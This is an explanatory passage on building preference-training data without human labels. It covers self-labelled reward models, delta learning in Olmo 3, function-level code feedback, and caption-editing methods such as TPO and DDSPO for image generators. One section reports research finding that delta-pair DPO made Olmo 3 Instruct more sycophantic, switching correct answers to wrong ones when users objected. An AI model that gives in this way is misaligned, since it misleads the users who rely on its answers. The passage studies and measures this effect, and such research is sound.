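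*Anyprefer* also illustrates the problem of circular evaluation. GPT-4o ranked the answers, chose which pairs to keep and then rated samples of the finished dataset above samples from two other datasets. That rating is weak evidence of quality, because the pipeline had already used GPT-4o's judgements to select the pairs. Correct answers to maths problems and completed robot tasks are much better evidence.

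The same concern applies when the grader is a different model with tastes similar to the judge's.

### When a model labels its own answers

Self-rewarding training uses the model to judge its own answers. This removes the need for a separate judge, but the model may miss its own errors. If it has wrongly learned that bread goes stale only because it dries out, it will tend to give that answer and also to prefer it when judging. Each round of training can then strengthen the mistake.

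Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, compared several kinds of self-labelling when training reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and expanded the dataset to eight times that size. Each reward model then picked the best of 16 answers to new prompts, and a stronger reward model, Skywork, scored the picks.

| Source of the extra labels | Anthropic's dialogues, before → after | Reddit summaries, before → after |
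|---|---|---|
| A separate reward model | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
| The model as judge | 1.49 → 1.77 | 0.69 → 0.95 |
| The model's own reward scores | 1.49 → 1.63 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| The probability the model gives each answer | 1.49 → 1.32 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| LENS (altered copies of human-labelled pairs) | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |

When the model labelled data by acting as judge, the results clearly improved, though less than with a separate reward model. Labels based on the model's own probabilities made the results worse than using no extra data. Both findings support the worry about self-labelling. Small models are likely to be worse judges, but the comparison covers only one model size, so it doesn't show how small a model has to be before self-labelling fails.

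The last row is Tao and colleagues' own method, LENS, which creates new data without writing any text. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. LENS trains a small network called a variational autoencoder to compress embeddings into a few numbers, 16 in practice, and to expand them again. Adding a little random noise η to the compressed version z and expanding the result with the decoder g gives a new embedding:

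$$\hat{e} = g(z + \eta)$$

Each variation keeps the label, preferred or rejected, of the answer it is based on. Tao and colleagues prove that the reward gap between preferred and rejected variations remains if the noise and the decoder's errors are small enough. In practice, too little noise added no variety, while too much made the labels unreliable.

Generating the data took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for writing and labelling new text. However, DPO needs the probability of each token in an actual answer, so it cannot use embeddings. LENS can only train a reward model, which can then rank real answers for DPO. New points close to the old ones also cannot reveal a preference missing from the 1,000 original pairs. Skywork supplied the scores, so the table measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

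### Pairs that need no judge

A developer can also decide in advance which source of answers to prefer. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from 2024, treats the example answers from SFT as preferred and the model's own answers to the same prompts as rejected. After each round, the improved model writes the rejected answers for the next one.

SPIN's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous version of the model as the reference. Under Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's ideal policy, SPIN with beta set to 1 imitates its examples, so training should stop improving the model once its answers match them. SPIN needs no new labels, but the quality of the examples limits how good the model can get. The speech study that always labelled real recordings as preferred used a similar setup, and DPO made the speech less intelligible.

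Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it could write itself, an approach they call delta learning. They first tested it on a trivial skill, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 sections per answer.

| Training data | Sections per answer after training |
|---|---|
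| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards three sections, as expected. With DPO, the model learned that more sections were better and added far more than any example in the data had, until nearly every word was a heading.

Pan and colleagues' formula also helps explain this. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two generators. Suppose the stronger generator gives the starch answer 60% of the time and the weaker one 20%, and both give the drying answer the rest of the time. The ratios are 3 for the starch answer and 0.5 for the drying answer. If the model in training already gives the starch answer 70% of the time and beta is 1, the ideal policy gives it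 (0.7 × 3)/(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 93% of the time. Imitating the stronger generator would lower this to 60%.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced all the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, using Qwen 2.5 3B to write the preferred answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write the rejected ones. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on these pairs with DPO raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored 57.5.

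Model size also predicted fairly well which answer was better. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs.

The two models that generate the answers must differ enough in quality. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average gap in GPT-4o's scores widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training lowered the probability of answers that were better than Tülu's own.

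### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) describes the best-known use of the method. To train the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the team took preferred answers to 200,000 prompts from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers to the same prompts from Qwen3 0.6B. They chose this approach partly because few open reasoning models were available to supply a judge with varied answers.

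On an early 7-billion-parameter version, the average scores on ten benchmarks were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 |
| More SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More imitation hurt performance and comparison improved it, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two teachers were not both weak, because Qwen3 32B scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The developers suggest that its answers were weaker than the examples Olmo had already seen in SFT. DPO mainly improved maths, coding and reasoning, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

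In a separate test with one run per setting, reinforcement learning with automatic checks reached 71.9 when it started from the SFT model and 74.1 when it started from the DPO model. The benefit of delta learning therefore lasted into the next stage of training.

The version for ordinary chat, Olmo 3 Instruct, combines the two methods. Its preference data includes 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). Olmo's developers found that delta pairs and judged pairs each added something the other lacked.

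### What else differs between the two models

A larger model's answers differ from a smaller one's in more than quality. They may be longer, for example, or use more headings. DPO cannot identify which differences matter, and Curci and colleagues argue that using the same two generators throughout makes this problem worse.

Suppose one generator shows a stylistic habit in a share p_c of its answers and the other in a share p_r. Someone who knew only which answer showed the habit, and guessed when that didn't settle it, could identify the preferred answer with accuracy

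$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not change this. With many generators, the model that uses more headings will sometimes write the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one, so headings become a less reliable clue.

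In the researchers' data, Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In a dataset with many generators and an AI judge, the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the preferred answers to maths problems from the rejected ones.

They then trained several models with up to 8 billion parameters on the same prompts with different answers. The judged dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average score by 4.8 points, while datasets built from single pairs of generators lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Mixing nine generators without a judge gave better results than single pairs for three of the four models tested, but still much worse results than the judged data.

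These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that delta pairs worked about as well as judged data when training OLMo 2 7B. Delta pairs raised the model's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the judged data. The two teams used different generators, benchmarks and sizes of OLMo 2, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Mixing delta and judged pairs, as Olmo 3 does, is a sensible precaution.

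Blank and colleagues found a more serious side effect, sycophantic agreement. They asked a model factual questions and, when it answered correctly, had the user object. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the sycophancy rate, meaning the share of these cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

Most of the increase came from the delta pairs. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. Qwen3 32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO trained that difference into the model. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of generators, the ratio between the generators' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result.

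Reading the data would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. KTO and five other preference methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so changing the loss does not solve the problem. Measuring how the generators behave before choosing them might solve it.

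### Running the code

A program can be run, so its label need not depend on anyone's opinion. But one label for a whole program is crude, because a single faulty function makes every correct function around it count as undesirable. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* gives each function its own KTO label:

1. A 32-billion-parameter coding model rewrites a known correct solution as several functions, then writes tests for each one. The software keeps only rewrites that pass the problem's original tests, and only function tests that the correct solution passes.
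2. The model in training receives the outline of the program and fills in the functions eight times.
3. The original tests label each whole program.
4. To label a function, the software inserts it into the correct solution and runs that function's tests.

The loss is the usual KTO loss for the whole program plus a KTO term for each function, based on the log-ratio of that function's tokens. The main experiments used models with 1.5, 3 and 6.7 billion parameters and about 6,600 to 11,400 programs each. The table shows how many problems the 3-billion-parameter model solved on two hard benchmarks.

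| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| KTO, whole programs | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| KTO, with function labels from tests | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| KTO, with function labels from GPT-5.4 mini | 9.5% | 11.2% |

The gains are small. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the model solved two more with function labels than with ordinary KTO. But the advantage held in all three repeated runs, and the other two models improved by 0.4 to 0.7 points. There was little difference on easier benchmarks.

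The evidence that the labels find real faults is stronger. Replacing the functions labelled as faulty with correct ones repaired 75% of the failed programs, compared with 33% when the same number of functions was chosen at random. The labels also caught faults that the original tests had missed, and ignoring those cases removed the advantage on BigCodeBench Hard.

The last row of the table directly compares a judge with a test. GPT-5.4 mini read each function and its tests, then predicted whether the function would pass. It correctly judged 94% of the functions that failed but only 52% of those that passed. Overall, it agreed with the tests 73% of the time, but its errors mostly marked good code as bad, and the model trained on its labels did worse on BigCodeBench Hard than before training.

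Tests can also miss errors. In one case, the only test for a function used an empty input, so a wrong function passed. When the researchers introduced small errors into correct functions, the tests caught 93% of the errors. The method also needs problems that divide neatly into functions, which excluded the hardest competition problems. Preparing the data for the 3-billion-parameter model took about 78 processor-hours, more than half of them spent writing tests.

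## Can mismatched captions replace human preferences for images?

Mismatched captions can replace some human preferences. A language model can cheaply write captions that no longer fit their pictures, and training on them can make a model follow prompts more closely. But an altered caption cannot show which of two correct pictures people would find more attractive. The main method of this kind, text preference optimisation (TPO), raised an old image generator's scores on automatic metrics, though ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement.

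### One image with two captions

Diffusion-DPO compares two images made for the same prompt. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such images differ in many ways the prompt doesn't specify. If the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, one image may win because the number is legible, but the backgrounds, poses and lighting will differ too. The label applies to the whole image, so training also pushes the model towards the winner's background.

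Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues introduced TPO in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*. Each record contains one image x, its true caption c^w and an altered caption c^l. Training makes the image more likely under the true caption than under the altered one, relative to the reference model. In one example, the edit changes "inside" to "outside", so the altered caption no longer matches the layout in the picture.

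KTO also pairs prompts with the wrong outputs, but only to set its reference point. Tango 2 generated a new sound clip from each altered description, while TPO needs no new images.

### How a language model alters the caption

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the altered captions, using four kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | What it changes | Possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Which objects appear, and how many | "three trees" to "five trees" |
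| Attribute | Material, texture or style | "a wooden table" to "a marble table" |
| Spatial | Position, pose or movement | "inside" to "outside" |
| Contextual | Background, weather, lighting or setting | "at noon" to "at dusk" |

The researchers instructed Gemini to change only one element, so that pictures matching the two captions would look similar. They also ruled out colour changes, which they considered trivial.

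Captions with small edits have an advantage over captions borrowed from other pictures. *FineGen* (2026), which describes a way to build image-caption datasets, explains that a model can usually reject a borrowed caption by using the overall scene, without learning about details.

However, a small edit may leave the caption true. *FineGen* gives the example of changing "a happy dog" to "a playful dog", which could describe the same picture. Its software therefore checks each altered caption against the image. TPO's instructions gave Gemini only the caption, so it could not make this check. The instructions also allowed Gemini to add descriptive detail, which could easily produce another true caption.

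Cheng Xian and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may miss subtle differences in meaning or sound unnatural, and that using a single language model limits the variety of the edits.

### Deriving TDPO

DPO's derivation relies on two outputs sharing a prompt, which makes the β log Z(x) term cancel. TPO has two prompts and one output. Its version of DPO, called TDPO, gets round this by treating the image as the prompt and the caption as the output. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance of preferring the true caption:

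$$P(c^w \succ c^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(c^w, x) - r(c^l, x)\big)$$

DPO's formula for the reward becomes

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(c \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An image generator models the probability of an image given a caption, not the other way round. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}$$

Substituting this into the reward gives

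$$r(c,x) = \beta\left[\log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \log \frac{p^*(c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)} - \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The captions come from a dataset, so the derivation assumes that training does not change how common each caption is. This makes p*(c) equal to p_ref(c), and the logarithm of their ratio is zero. The terms containing only p(x) and Z(x) depend on the image alone. Both captions share the image, so these terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss is

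$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid c^w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c^w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid c^l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c^l)}\right)\right]$$

Swapping the roles of image and caption means that the KL penalty behind this derivation gives little protection against a fall in image quality. The penalty restrains the probabilities of captions for a given image, but it does not directly restrain the images that the model generates for a given caption.

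For a diffusion model, TDPO replaces the log-ratios with differences in denoising error, as Diffusion-DPO does. Let d(c) be the policy's error minus the reference model's error when both receive the same noisy image and caption c:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-TDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(d_\theta(c^w) - d_\theta(c^l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose a picture shows a bicycle inside a garage, and beta is 5,000, as in the study.

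| Caption | Reference model's error | Policy's error | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle inside a garage | 0.1200 | 0.1198 | −0.0002 |
| A bicycle outside a garage | 0.1210 | 0.1211 | +0.0001 |

The margin is 5,000 × 0.0003 = 1.5, and the loss is 0.20, down from 0.69 before training. Both rows use the same picture with the same noise, so differences in lighting or background cannot affect the comparison.

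### TKTO and a limit on the negative examples

TKTO applies KTO to the same data. Each image and caption form a separate record, with a label w of +1 if they match and −1 if they do not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-TKTO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\Big(w\,\big(-\beta\,d_\theta(c) - z_0\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The reference point z₀ is the average implicit reward in the batch, or zero if the average is negative.

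With these losses alone, image quality began to fall after several hundred steps. The TPO paper attributes this to unstable updates from the negative examples. TDPO's loss can keep falling as the error under the altered caption rises. Because the same network handles both captions, which may differ by only one word, raising that error can easily harm its predictions under the original caption.

The researchers solved this by capping the policy's error under the altered caption at the reference model's error plus a fixed allowance. With an allowance of 0.0005 in the bicycle example, raising the error above 0.1215 would no longer reduce the loss. Beyond that point, the loss can fall only if the model gets better at denoising the picture under its true caption, which is also the aim of SFT.

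### SFT accounts for most of the gain

All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team first trained it with SFT on more than 780,000 captioned images generated by OpenAI's much stronger DALL·E 3. They then trained the resulting model further with TDPO or TKTO on the first 100,000 of those images.

For comparison, they also trained Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO without human labels. They treated the dataset's image as preferred and the image that the SFT model generated from each altered caption as rejected.

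The table shows how often each model scored higher than the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 400 prompts from the HPSv2 test set.

| Training | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.25% | 52.00% | 75.75% | 76.00% |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 77.00% | 54.75% | 59.00% | 70.00% |
| SFT, then TDPO | 83.25% | 56.00% | 79.00% | 82.25% |
| SFT, then Diffusion-KTO | 80.25% | 53.75% | 76.00% | 76.75% |
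| SFT, then TKTO | 80.00% | 55.75% | 81.00% | 80.75% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. SFT alone raised the PickScore win rate to 76%, and TDPO added another 7 points. With 400 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points. But TDPO also beat SFT on three other sets of prompts, by 4 to 8 points on PickScore and about 5 on CLIP, so chance is unlikely to explain TDPO's advantage.

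The small gains on CLIP are surprising, because TPO is meant to improve how well images match their text. Even after TDPO, the model had a higher CLIP score than the original on only 56% to 58% of prompts.

Diffusion-DPO was a weak competitor in this setting, scoring worse than SFT alone on HPSv2 and ImageReward. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated the rejected images instead, Diffusion-DPO's win rate recovered to 76.5% on HPSv2 and rose to 79.5% on PickScore, still below TDPO. Diffusion-KTO was more competitive, roughly matching TKTO on PickScore in the table and beating it by 3 points on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

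The study includes no model that continued SFT during the second stage, so it is unclear how much of TDPO's lead comes from the altered captions. More SFT would probably have helped only a little, because the SFT loss had already levelled off.

### Comparison with training on human choices

In another experiment, the team trained TDPO and TKTO on Pick-a-Pic, using only the winning image from each pair and its prompt. They compared the results with published scores for methods trained on the same dataset. These include direct score preference optimisation (DSPO), a 2025 method that also learns from human-labelled pairs. The win rates against Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts were:

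| Training | Training data | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Single images | 70.20% | 61.20% | 84.20% | 76.40% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Human-labelled pairs | 71.60% | 58.80% | 70.20% | 63.60% |
| TDPO | Winning images, altered prompts | 70.60% | 62.60% | 75.80% | 75.80% |
| Diffusion-KTO | Human likes and dislikes | 71.40% | 60.02% | 84.40% | 77.00% |
| TKTO | Winning images, altered prompts | 74.60% | 63.80% | 71.40% | 74.00% |
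| DSPO | Human-labelled pairs | 73.60% | 61.80% | 84.80% | 78.00% |

TKTO did best on PickScore and CLIP but was 13 points behind Diffusion-KTO on HPSv2. That gap was 17 points on PartiPrompts. TDPO beat Diffusion-DPO on three of the four metrics and was a point behind on PickScore.

Cheng Xian and colleagues suggest that TKTO fell behind because it did not use the human comparisons. This does not fully explain the gap, because SFT does not compare images either and scored 84.20% on HPSv2. The scores for SFT and the other earlier methods came from another team, so differences in training settings may also have contributed.

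The captions may be part of the problem. TPO assumes that the original caption accurately describes the image, but a Pick-a-Pic prompt is a user's request, which the image may only partly fulfil. If someone asks for three trees and the winning image has five, changing "three" to "five" in the caption makes the correct description the negative example.

### Which edits matter

The team also trained models with each kind of edit left out. On about 1,600 PartiPrompts, the win rates against Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

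| Edits left out | TDPO: PickScore | TDPO: CLIP | TKTO: PickScore | TKTO: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 57.3% | 73.6% | 57.3% |
| Attribute | 74.3% | 56.3% | 72.4% | 57.4% |
| Content | 75.2% | 55.6% | 74.9% | 56.1% |
| Contextual | 73.6% | 57.1% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Spatial | 76.4% | 56.4% | 74.4% | 57.0% |

Most of the differences could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. The clearest effect is that TKTO's PickScore win rate dropped by 4.4 points without contextual edits. Leaving out content edits lowered the CLIP results for both methods, which makes sense because these edits change what the picture should contain.

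Leaving out spatial edits, such as the inside/outside example, slightly raised PickScore for both methods. Cheng Xian and colleagues suggest that words such as "left" and "right" are unreliable because captions often don't specify the viewpoint. Making two or three edits to each caption instead of one did not consistently help.

### How free is the free lunch?

The paper calls TPO a "free lunch" because the method needs no new human preference labels. This is true of the training data in the main experiment, but human preferences still entered the work in other ways.

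During training, the researchers saved several versions of each model and kept the one that scored best on 500 prompts, using four automatic metrics. Three of the study's five metrics (PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward) were trained on human choices, so at least two of the four used for selection were too. This selection also helped the competing methods, so it does not explain TDPO's lead, but a developer with no preference data at all could not have selected models this way.

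In the Pick-a-Pic experiment, TPO trained only on the winning images, but people had chosen those winners. The main experiment also depended on a large supply of images from a better generator. A developer working on one of the best current models could not so easily find a much stronger one to copy from.

The evidence is also narrow. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and SFT on better pictures helps it far more than it helps newer models. The study reports no human ratings of the results, and its "human preference scores" come from reward models.

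### Following the prompt and looking good

Training on mismatched captions can teach a model to draw two portals when the prompt asks for two, but it can't teach the model which of two such pictures looks better, because each comparison uses two captions for the same picture.

Suppose training triples the probability of one well-lit picture under both the matching and the mismatched caption. Both log-ratios rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, so the margin between them doesn't change, and neither does the TDPO loss. TDPO therefore doesn't reward the model for favouring better pictures regardless of caption. That improvement would appear in the image term, which the derivation cancels.

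The aesthetic score still rose, even though it ignores the prompt. On the HPSv2 prompts, the win rate on this score was 66.75% after SFT and 73.75% after TDPO. Imitation may explain the rise, because once the error under the altered caption reaches its cap, TDPO trains the model to denoise attractive DALL·E 3 pictures, much as SFT does.

Cheng Xian and colleagues reply that fidelity to the prompt and human preference go together. They measured how much larger each model's denoising error was under an altered caption than under the true one:

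$$\text{implicit preference score} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c^l)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c^w)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Models with a higher score also tended to do better on the preference metrics. The paper includes examples from a dataset of human choices between images from strong recent models. In one pair, people preferred an image of two androids holding hands, as requested in the prompt, to one of them just standing together.

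The examples make it plausible that fidelity is part of what people want. The correlation is weaker evidence, because it covers only a few related models and PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all take the prompt into account. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) scores how well an image represents the text, then adds a separate score, trained on images alone, for beauty and detail.

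### DDSPO: learning from a degraded prompt

Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, use altered prompts differently. Their method, DDSPO, starts with a prompt c and a degraded version c⁻, which they usually make by deleting 40% to 70% of the words at random. The reference model generates an image from each prompt. The software adds noise to both images, and the reference model predicts that noise, using the full prompt for one image and the degraded prompt for the other.

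These predictions replace the real noise as the training targets. The policy always receives the full prompt. If x^w is the noisy version of the image from the full prompt and x^l that of the image from the degraded one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDSPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,(A - B)\big)\Big]$$

$$A = \lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x^w, c)\rVert^2$$

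$$B = \lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l, c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x^l, c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l, c^-) - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l, c)\rVert^2$$

A penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model's normal behaviour. B grows as the policy moves away from the reference model's behaviour on the degraded prompt.

Suppose the reference model predicts a noise value of 1.0 with the full prompt and 0.6 with the degraded one, for both images. If the policy predicts 1.1, A is 0.1² = 0.01, and B is 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. B is larger than A, so the loss falls. The policy responds to the missing words more strongly than the reference model does.

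In TPO, the model compares two captions for an existing image, while DDSPO trains it to avoid the behaviour that an incomplete prompt produces. DDSPO can also use the model's own images instead of DALL·E 3 pictures, which makes its gains harder to attribute to imitating a better generator.

### Results on newer models

Kim and colleagues tested DDSPO on five models, including SANA, an efficient 2024 generator, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8 billion parameters. The table shows their GenEval scores.

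| Model | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.425 | 0.505 |
| SDXL | 0.523 | 0.605 |
| SANA | 0.681 | 0.727 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.712 | 0.738 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.717 | 0.744 |

All five models improved overall, though the stronger ones gained less. Some individual skills got worse. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score for giving each object the right colour rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but its counting score fell from 0.66 to 0.52.

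On SDXL, DDSPO scored about the same as IterComp, which relies on human-labelled data and reached 0.611. Human preference labels therefore do not seem essential for teaching a model to follow prompts.

The altered prompts contribute more to DDSPO's improvement than the new loss does. When Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same generated pairs with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, its GenEval score rose to 0.484, a gain about three-quarters as large as DDSPO's. Those pairs resemble Tango 2's.

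Keeping the two predictions as separate targets also helped. A simpler version combined them into one target that pointed away from the degraded prompt, and its GenEval score fell to 0.320, well below the untrained model's.

DDSPO did make the images less realistic as a group. Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real photographs and should be low, rose from 13.1 to 16.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the training prompts, which produce images very unlike the photographs in the comparison.

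### Teaching taste with an uglier prompt

Since DDSPO's degraded prompt changes the target, it can also lower the quality of the picture the reference model aims for. Kim and colleagues tested this by having a language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite prompts so that they would produce less attractive images. They compared these rewrites with random deletion and with rewrites meant to make the images match the original prompt less well. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were:

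| How the prompt was degraded | GenEval | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.425 | 26.88 | 21.11 |
| Random deletion of words | 0.505 | 27.28 | 21.36 |
| Rewritten for a worse match | 0.485 | 27.25 | 21.36 |
| Rewritten for a less attractive image | 0.476 | 27.51 | 21.39 |

Each kind of degradation improved all three scores, which partly supports the claim that fidelity and preference go together. But deleting words improved fidelity the most, while asking for uglier images improved the preference scores the most.

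Training for visual quality does not guarantee fidelity either. Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), which uses a reward model to choose between possible denoising steps, raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Kim and colleagues applied SPO to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to improve fidelity, the model's GenEval score fell from 0.425 to 0.395.

On HPSv2 with SDXL, label-free DDSPO scored 28.78, slightly higher than the 28.55 for Diffusion-DPO trained on human pairs. DDSPO trained on human pairs scored 29.09. The label-free version gets its preference signal from Llama's descriptions of unattractive pictures and the reference model's response to them, both of which depend on earlier human data.

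Kim and colleagues' human study tested only the version of DDSPO trained on human-labelled pairs. Fifteen people compared its images with Diffusion-DPO's for 30 prompts. They preferred DDSPO overall in 42.9% of judgements and Diffusion-DPO in 36.0%, and the rest were ties. This lead is within the margin of error, and it is not evidence about the label-free version.

*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) uses a similar contrast with lists of good and bad attributes. A fine-tuned expert model predicts the noise under each list. A second model, given only the content prompt, learns to follow the predictions made with the good list and avoid those made with the bad one. This can teach more specific preferences than a generic request for an ugly picture, but someone first has to decide which attributes are desirable.

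### Comparing maps instead of captions

Keeping the image fixed also works for more precise instructions. *CPO* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced condition preference optimisation, in which the instruction is a map of the picture that shows, for example, a person's pose, the outlines of objects or the distance to each surface. The correct map is preferred. To make the rejected map, the software generates an image from the correct map and extracts a new map from that image. Current models follow maps imperfectly, so the two maps usually differ.

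The researchers first tried ordinary Diffusion-DPO for poses. They generated 20 images per prompt and paired the one that followed the pose best with the one that followed it worst. They kept only pairs in which the better match also had a clearly higher ImageReward score, which removed about half of them. Even so, one winning image had a strange round mark on a motorcycle, and training would have encouraged the mark along with the pose. Comparing maps for one fixed image avoids this problem.

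Lyu and colleagues report that the remaining error fell by 70% to 80% for poses, by more than 10% for maps of which object is where, and by 2% to 5% for outlines and depth. These errors measure how far the generated picture differs from the map, so the results don't show which pictures people prefer. They still offer useful support for TPO's basic idea, on a task where a detector can measure whether the model followed the instruction.

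The team also had to limit the contrast between the two maps. A rejected map is often only slightly wrong, so training stops increasing the difference in denoising error once it reaches a set margin. TPO caps the error under an altered caption for a similar reason.

### Combining captions with human choices

*Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) creates preference pairs without human ranking by transforming images during training instead of changing captions. This could teach visual quality, which an altered caption cannot, although what the model learns depends on the chosen transformations.

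Xu and colleagues keep the human labels and use the prompt to work out which differences between the images matter. Their method, token-oriented preference optimisation (ToPO), adds the same noise to both images in a human-labelled pair and finds where the reference model's errors differ most. It then gives more weight to areas that the model associates with words in the prompt. For the robot with the number 42, the digits should count for more than the background.

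In a blind study on SDXL, raters preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the question. ToPO still uses human choices to determine which image is better, so it can learn about taste as well as fidelity. But this means it needs the labelled pairs that TPO was designed to avoid.

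## Can rewritten prompts yield more training pairs for text?

Rewriting a prompt can turn two existing answers into an extra training pair, because an answer that is wrong for one prompt may be right for a similar one. Such pairs have helped models follow detailed instructions. However, the most recent method, Bidirectional Preference Synthesis (BPS), added only 282 reversed pairs to 1,443 ordinary ones.

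Suppose a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points on why bread goes stale, and the model gives an accurate answer in three. A corrected answer with two bullet points should rank above it. If the prompt had asked for three, the original answer should rank higher.

| Prompt asks for | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two bullet points | Two bullet points | Three bullet points |
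| Three bullet points | Three bullet points | Two bullet points |

Each row is an ordinary preference pair, with two answers to one prompt, so DPO's loss needs no changes.

Without the bottom row, the three-point answer appears in the DPO training data only as a rejected response. Because the same parameters handle every prompt, training may make the model less likely to write three bullet points even when someone asks for them.

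Related methods also changed the prompt. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a model writes a good answer to a modified instruction, and that answer serves as the rejected answer to the original instruction. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) built datasets in which added context reverses the preference. Existing preference models sometimes ignored the context, and training on these datasets helped.

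### IOPO: comparing prompts as well as answers

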